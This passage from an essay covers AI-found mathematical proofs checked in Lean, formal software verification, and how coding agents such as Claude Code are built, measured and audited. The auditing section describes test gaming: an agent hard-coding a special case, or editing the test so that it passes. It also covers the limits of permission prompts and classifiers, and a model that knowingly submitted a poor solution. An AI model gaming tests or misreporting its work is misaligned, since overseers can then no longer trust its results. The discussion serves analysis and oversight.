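In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede deny that the achievement should be called a proof. They argue that a proof traditionally gives mathematicians reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle anyone can work through it alone. That requires an argument that people can understand and share. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and philosophers usually explain their authority by saying that someone could turn them into complete formal proofs. This view treats a readable proof as an approximation to an ideal formal one. De Toffoli and Duede want to reverse that order and treat a proof as, above all, something that gives people insight.

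In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), written a week before the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards believing them as basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Computer checking reduces the need to rely on authority. When mathematicians accept a long proof from another field, they usually rely on a few experts who have read it. With the Riemann proof, anyone who can use a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check in under four minutes. They can also choose which kernel to run or write a new one. They still have to trust a program, but many people can test it, and concern for reputation doesn't affect its result. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this trust is warranted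 by observed behaviour and, for con-leche, also by a proof.

Another reply appeals to what people want mathematics for. Before the announcement, Hales wrote that what mattered to him about mathematics was its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Mathematicians have proved many results assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now unconditional whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. An engineer who relies on a bound for the primes gains nothing from knowing about theta lifts.

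De Toffoli and Duede could accept both replies and still hold that mathematicians want something more. Persiflage, who greeted the news with "Amazing!", also tells students that understanding is the goal. The disagreement is then partly about the word "proof", since a stricter definition would leave the theorem just as true. But "empty" seems the wrong word for the proof. Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related functions, although that result still depends on three published theorems. A method that others can extend so quickly contains ideas that a person or a system can reuse. AI did much of the work of extending it, so this is weaker evidence that people have understood those ideas.

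### Software, and fields without a formal check

In his comments of 22 November, Marcus gave Lean and its library some of the credit and doubted that the method would carry over to fields without formal checks. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the similar possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

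Lean made the result certain, but its role in the discovery is less clear. Alpöge describes guiding the argument by analogy and presents the formalization as an additional task that he and Claude did. The Olympiad results show that models can find proofs a few pages long without a checker. In an argument of 250,000 pages, an undetected mistake near the beginning could waste all the work after it, so a checker may be much more useful during the search for a proof of that length.

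Software is a good test of the doubt because it is outside pure mathematics but has exact rules. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). He told The Peterman Post that Lean can verify a program if its users can express in mathematics what they care about. One common technique attaches two statements to each piece of code, one that must be true before it runs and one that must be true afterwards. A proof shows that the first always leads to the second, and the proofs for the pieces combine into a proof for the whole program.

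Stating what a program should do takes some thought, even when the program is simple. Suppose a developer asks for a routine that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The developer must also specify that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof that a routine meets both requirements then covers every possible list, which no amount of testing could.

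Amazon uses Lean in this way for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to the Lean project, engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model, such as that an explicit ban always overrides a permission. Customers use a separate program, which engineers compare with the model by running both on the same inputs. The proofs cover only the model, so a difference between the two that the tests never trigger would go unnoticed.

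The Riemann proof depended on verified software, since con-leche is a program with a proof of its own correctness. Lean's methods have therefore already spread to at least one other field, software. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura discusses extending them to a whole stack of verified software, which would matter more as AI agents write more of the code.

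Marcus's doubt is sound if it is about which qualities can be formally specified, rather than which subjects they belong to. A web page is software, but nobody can write a formula for whether it is pleasant to use. A program can check that a wedding stays within its budget and that no guest has two seats, but not that the speeches are kind. When a program can't check the result, the system gets feedback from people or from another network, and both can misjudge it.

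## Hybrid systems in use, and surveys of researchers

Many people who use a hybrid system at work are programmers using a coding agent, which takes a request in English, then reads, edits and runs code until the task is done. Coding agents are the main evidence in a recent dispute over whether hybrids have already won, so it matters which of their parts are symbolic and what those parts contribute.

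### What a coding agent combines

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the conventional program that connects the model to files, tools and the user. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. At the centre of each is a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

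```
repeat:
    send the conversation so far to the model
    if the model asks for no tool, stop
    check each request against the permission rules
    run the permitted ones and add the results to the conversation
```

The agent's tools include text search, file editing and a command line, which it can use to run a compiler or tests. According to *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model in Anthropic's product chooses each action, and the harness carries it out or blocks it. The model has no other access to the computer.

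The eleven harnesses find code by searching for exact strings and file names, or by using a parser that recognises the grammatical parts of a program. None uses embeddings. A search for "expiry" finds every line that contains the word but misses a function called "timeout", which an embedding search might find. The model makes up for this by searching for related words too. So the symbolic tool matches exact text and the network supplies the related words, much as Minsky thought different representations should complement each other.

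Coding agents store little symbolic knowledge about their work. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on investigations of cloud computer systems, and reports that such agents keep no model of their surroundings between questions and rebuild whatever structure they need each time. Claude Code does keep some information, mostly in text files of instructions and notes that a person can open and edit.

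### Marcus's claim about Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 a packaging mistake exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. In April, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* argued that the leak vindicated what he had said for 25 years. He wrote that at the centre of the product was a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, and that much of it was a single if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thought McCarthy and Minsky would have recognised it at once as classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

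Marcus links to Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which gives the same figures but presents the code as an example of bad engineering. The 3,167 lines are a single function inside print.ts. According to a programmer quoted in the article, it handles rate limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins, switching models and recovering from interruptions, among other jobs. The programmer thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. Marcus agrees that the symbolic code is "a mess".

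The file, print.ts, is also a poor choice for the centre of the system. "Print" is the name of Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a way to run it from scripts. Coder Rocks' *Inside Claude Code* traces each command through the source and finds that print.ts handles input and output for this mode. A request typed in an interactive terminal session normally goes through other files. The loop that every mode shares is in query.ts, and both Coder Rocks and Liu and colleagues describe it as a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools and repeats.

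Most of Claude Code is nevertheless conventional software. Liu and colleagues repeat an outside estimate that only 1.6% of the code deals with AI decisions and 98.4% is supporting machinery. But the line count is a poor guide to where the ability comes from, since it leaves out the model's weights. Anthropic's engineers wrote few rules about how to solve a programming problem. According to Liu and colleagues, the engineers invested in reliable tools and error recovery and left planning to the model. A University of Virginia course uses this design to teach that builders of agents shouldn't "second-guess the model with elaborate decision trees".

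### How much the harness contributes

Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better *because* it is neurosymbolic can be tested by keeping the model and changing the harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports such a test. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how many hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally uses its own simple harnesses. One, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. Another, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then executes the highest-rated action.

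METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times to compare them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The test is limited because METR's tasks ran without a person, whereas the products are built for users who check in and redirect the work, and because both models are now about a year old. Still, if hundreds of thousands of lines of symbolic code were the reason for Claude Code's success, they should have made some visible difference. Barbaste and colleagues point to a similar case, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. Its reported scores on a standard set of software repairs are in the same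 range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, with different models and at different dates, so the comparison is only rough.

METR compared two hybrids, since ReAct and mini-SWE-agent also let the model run commands and read the results. It found that the more elaborate hybrid was no better, which doesn't mean that the symbolic parts are useless. Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the surrounding system often matters as much as the model, and that this helps explain why Claude Code seems more capable than the same model in a plain chat window. Raschka and METR may both be right, because a chat window without tools can't run a test. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which software automatically improved a harness that began with only a command line. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory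 and the code between model and tools, while rewriting the model's general instructions did not help on its own.

Being able to run code and see what happens probably helps a great deal, and much of the rest of the system probably serves other purposes, such as safety, lower cost and convenience. Measuring this directly would require a third arm that uses the same model with no tools.

### Whether calling ordinary software counts

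Claude Code is a hybrid under the broad definition, which requires only that a system use both kinds of representation. So is a chatbot with a calculator, and teaching slides from UNC Charlotte include the heading "LLMs with Tools are Neuro-Symbolic". Belle and Marcus also count code interpreters, though they express doubt about Python in a footnote. Marcus drops that reservation in his post on Claude Code, where he writes that a model that calls code is using symbolic AI for an important part of the work.

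A narrower definition requires the symbolic part to represent knowledge about the problem and to reason with it, as DeepProbLog's addition rule or the rules about penguins do. The branches in print.ts don't meet this definition because they represent facts about rate limits and plugins, not about the problem the user is working on, such as a fault in a payroll program.

The objection to Marcus is that he has moved from the narrow definition to the broad one while still claiming to have been proved right. Belle and Marcus had argued that language models would need a separate "logical oracle or solver", and Marcus had long called for explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. Researchers such as Sutton and Hinton disagreed with that bold thesis, but nobody disputed that a useful AI product contains if-then statements. ChatGPT checked passwords with ordinary code on the day it was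 released, and if that makes it neurosymbolic, the term no longer distinguishes one product from another.

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, and he has since said that his 2022 essay on deep learning "hitting a wall" already called for symbolic tools. He also treats Claude Code as the beginning of a longer programme, with knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come. He predicted that developers would add symbolic tools to networks, and they did. But the leak doesn't support the stronger prediction that they would have to write down knowledge of the subject in symbols.

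A compiler with a type checker would have been a better example for him. It applies exact rules about a programming language to code the network has written. If that code adds a date to a customer's name, the type checker rejects the line and reports the reason. This is symbolic reasoning about the problem itself, and it passes the narrow test. But it required no new idea from AI research, since programmers had built such tools for their own use decades earlier. Like the rules of chess, it is also compatible with Sutton's lesson, since its rules don't specify how to write a good program.

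### One repair, as an auditor would see it

Liu and colleagues follow a single request through Claude Code: "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts". Suppose the test concerns login tokens, and checks that a token which expires at 15:00 is refused at 15:00. The agent searches for the relevant code, finds that the comparison is off by a moment, changes one character and runs the test again:

```
before:   allowed = now <= expiry
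after:    allowed = now <  expiry
```

Someone who wanted to audit this repair could read a good deal of what happened.

| Step | What the auditor can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Each search, and each file the agent opened | Why the model chose those search terms and passed over other files |
| Getting permission | The command, the rule that applied and the user's answer | In automatic mode, what led a neural classifier to judge the command safe |
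| Editing | The code before and after | Why the model preferred this repair to another |
| Testing | The command and its output | Whether the model took account of cases the test leaves out |
| Reporting | The model's closing explanation | Whether the explanation matches the computation |

Claude Code saves its sessions in mostly append-only logs and keeps any subagents' work in separate files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a company can also export permission decisions and other events. Each event includes the user's prompt ID, so an auditor can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction. However, when a conversation gets too long, the harness gives the model a summary of the earlier part, so an auditor reading the full log may see details that the model no longer had.

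The auditor cannot see the right-hand column because they have no access to the model's activations, and any reasoning the model writes out may not be faithful.

Some of the controls don't depend on knowing the model's reasons. The handbook treats an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. The model will probably comply if a team writes "never publish this code" in the project file, but if the team forbids the command, the harness refuses it whatever the model outputs. A ban overrides any permission, even a more specific one. *Hooks* run a command automatically at fixed points. In an example from *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a hook checks the style of the code after every change to a file, whether or not the model would have chosen to check it.

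Permission prompts rely on people and are a weaker safeguard. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of them, and infer that people stop reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, since most requests may deserve approval, but it is a reason to doubt that users examine each command before approving it. Anthropic's response included an automatic mode in which a neural classifier judges many requests. The classifier may well catch more mistakes than a tired user, but its decisions are harder to inspect than a person's.

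Readable parts are useful when somebody reads them. According to a comment in the leaked source, one routine had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, wasting about 250,000 calls to the model every day. Tech Trenches reports that the fix took three lines of code. Nobody could find and repair a fault in a network's weights that easily. The leaked source also contains the function with 486 branch points. If each were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶ routes through it. The real number is smaller, but still too large for anyone to check all the ways the function might behave, even though every line is legible.

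### What passing the test establishes

When the test passes, the auditor knows that this version of the program, on this computer, refused a token that expired at 15:00 when the time was 15:00. If the whole test suite passes, the auditor knows as much about every case in it. This evidence comes from running the program, so it doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

It doesn't identify the repair. The agent could also have written

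```
allowed = now <= expiry and now != 15:00
```

which passes the test too. This version lets in a token that expires at 16:00 when the time is 16:00, and locks everybody out at 15:00. Or the agent could have left the program alone and changed the test to expect that the token is accepted. All three repairs produce the same green tick. The auditor can tell them apart by reading the changed lines, which takes seconds here and much longer when an agent has changed forty files.

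For this reason, METR did not rely on scores alone. It ran a program over its experiment records to look for cheating, and a person reviewed whatever the program flagged. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of a stray space or line break.

A test has a deeper flaw if it misstates what people want. Perhaps the company meant tokens to last through the final minute, in which case the original code was right and the agent broke it by following the test. A proof that the program refuses every expired token would cover all tokens at all times, but it would contain the same mistake about what "expired" means.

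### Knowledge graphs and format checks

Outside programming, good measurements of deployed hybrid systems are scarce, and most come from the companies that built them. Assistants that look facts up in a database are among the most common hybrids. Google's Knowledge Graph holds more than 500 billion facts, according to Scientific American. In an early example, a ChatGPT extension sent questions, such as how far Chicago is from Tokyo, to Wolfram Alpha, a system that computes answers from curated data. Belle and Marcus report that tests of such tools in 2023 had mixed results, partly because the models of the time were bad at turning word problems into the right calculations.

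*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (2024) describes a working system at LinkedIn. The company's engineers turned old support requests into a graph that divides each request into parts, such as the symptom and the solution, and links related requests. A language model converts a new question into a query, the database returns the matching part of the graph, and the model writes an answer. LinkedIn divided its support staff at random into two groups, and the median time to resolve an issue was 28.6% shorter in the group that used the system.

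Random assignment makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the other group had no AI assistant, so the 28.6% measures the effect of the whole assistant, not just the graph. Staff with a language model that searched the same requests as plain text might have saved nearly as much time. In a separate laboratory test, the graph found the right past requests more often than a plain text search did, which suggests that it contributed something.

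The clearest example of a rule-based check is a modest feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024 to enforce output formats. Software that receives a model's answer often needs it in an exact format, such as a number labelled "amount" followed by a yes or no labelled "approved". As the model writes, a program works out which tokens the format allows next and rules out the others, much as a semantic probabilistic layer removes forbidden combinations. On OpenAI's own test of complicated formats, the model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the check added. The model was the same in both cases, so the seven-point gain came from the symbolic check.

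*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), by Geng, Cooper and colleagues, is a more independent test, although some of the team had worked on one of the six programs it compares. It used about 10,000 formats, most of them from real use, and the best program could handle twice as many as the worst. Such a guarantee is therefore available only for formats that the checker supports. The checks raised accuracy on the tasks tested by up to about four percentage points, although some developers had feared they would make the models worse at reasoning.

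The guarantee covers only the format of an answer, so the system can still approve a $900 refund on a $90 order in a correctly formatted answer. To prevent this, someone has to write a rule about refunds, and adding that rule makes the system a hybrid under the narrow definition as well as the broad one.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Scientific American reports that the "vast majority" also said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and that most said a lot of symbolic AI would be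 needed. The magazine gives no percentages for these two answers.

The survey's wording doesn't support reading the 76% as a vote for hybrids, though it is sometimes quoted that way. Someone could expect scaling to fail because they think a new kind of network is needed, as Browning and LeCun do. The phrase "current AI approaches" was also ambiguous by 2025, when leading chatbots could already run code. The answers about neural networks alone and about symbolic AI bear more directly on the dispute.

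A survey like this records what informed people expect, but it can't establish what human-level intelligence requires, since nobody has built it. The respondents were also self-selected from a society whose conferences have long included planning, logic and knowledge representation. They probably thought better of symbolic methods than the staff of a company that trains language models would have. Academics may know more about the alternatives to scaling, but they may know less than people at the companies about how well scaling is working.

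Later results count against one part of the majority view. Four months after the report, language models won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad with no symbolic program to guide or correct them, so reasoning at that level doesn't require a logic engine. The medals don't settle whether a network alone could match people at everything, and the models tested in Humanity's First Exam still miscounted objects that most people count correctly.

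The question may become difficult to settle, because developers now routinely give their models tools. If one of these systems reached human-level intelligence, both camps could claim it as support for their view. The answer would depend largely on what counts as a heavy dose, since the loop in a working agent can be 100 lines long but call enormous compilers and databases.

### What researchers in the field work on

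*Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (2025), a systematic review by Brandon Colelough and William Regli of the University of Maryland, counts publications in the field. Such a count shows what researchers do, which can differ from what they say is important. Colelough and Regli began with 1,428 papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 167 that were relevant and had publicly available code. A paper could fall under several headings, so the shares for the headings add up to more than 100%.

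| Subject | Share of the 167 papers |
|---|---|
| Learning and inference | 63% |
| Knowledge representation | 44% |
| Logic and reasoning | 35% |
| Explainability and trustworthiness | 28% |
| Metacognition | 5% |

Advocates of hybrids often cite trust and explanation as reasons to build them. Yet only about 47 of these papers were about either, while more than twice as many were about learning and inference. Researchers might assume that a system is readable if it contains symbols, but the work on reasoning shortcuts shows that this is a mistake. The low share might also reflect how the papers were selected, because a study of whether people understand an explanation may have no code to publish and would have been excluded. The review counts papers and doesn't measure whether their systems were easier to trust.

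Metacognition, the subject of about eight papers, means a system's monitoring and control of its own thinking. Colelough told Scientific American that this is what the field most needs. He wants a "conductor" that decides when to use each part of a hybrid, and he said one that worked in any domain "would be AGI for me". Existing systems mostly just alternate between their parts. Minsky had given the conductor's job to his managing agencies.

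In a coding agent, the language model does a version of this job. It chooses between searching, editing and running a test, reads the result and changes course if the test fails. But METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 make a four-step plan, discover at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway. In another task, the same model used up most of a limited number of queries with a script that didn't print the answers. The logs show both mistakes but not what in the network led to them, because the model that directs the rest of the system is the only part that was trained rather than written by people.
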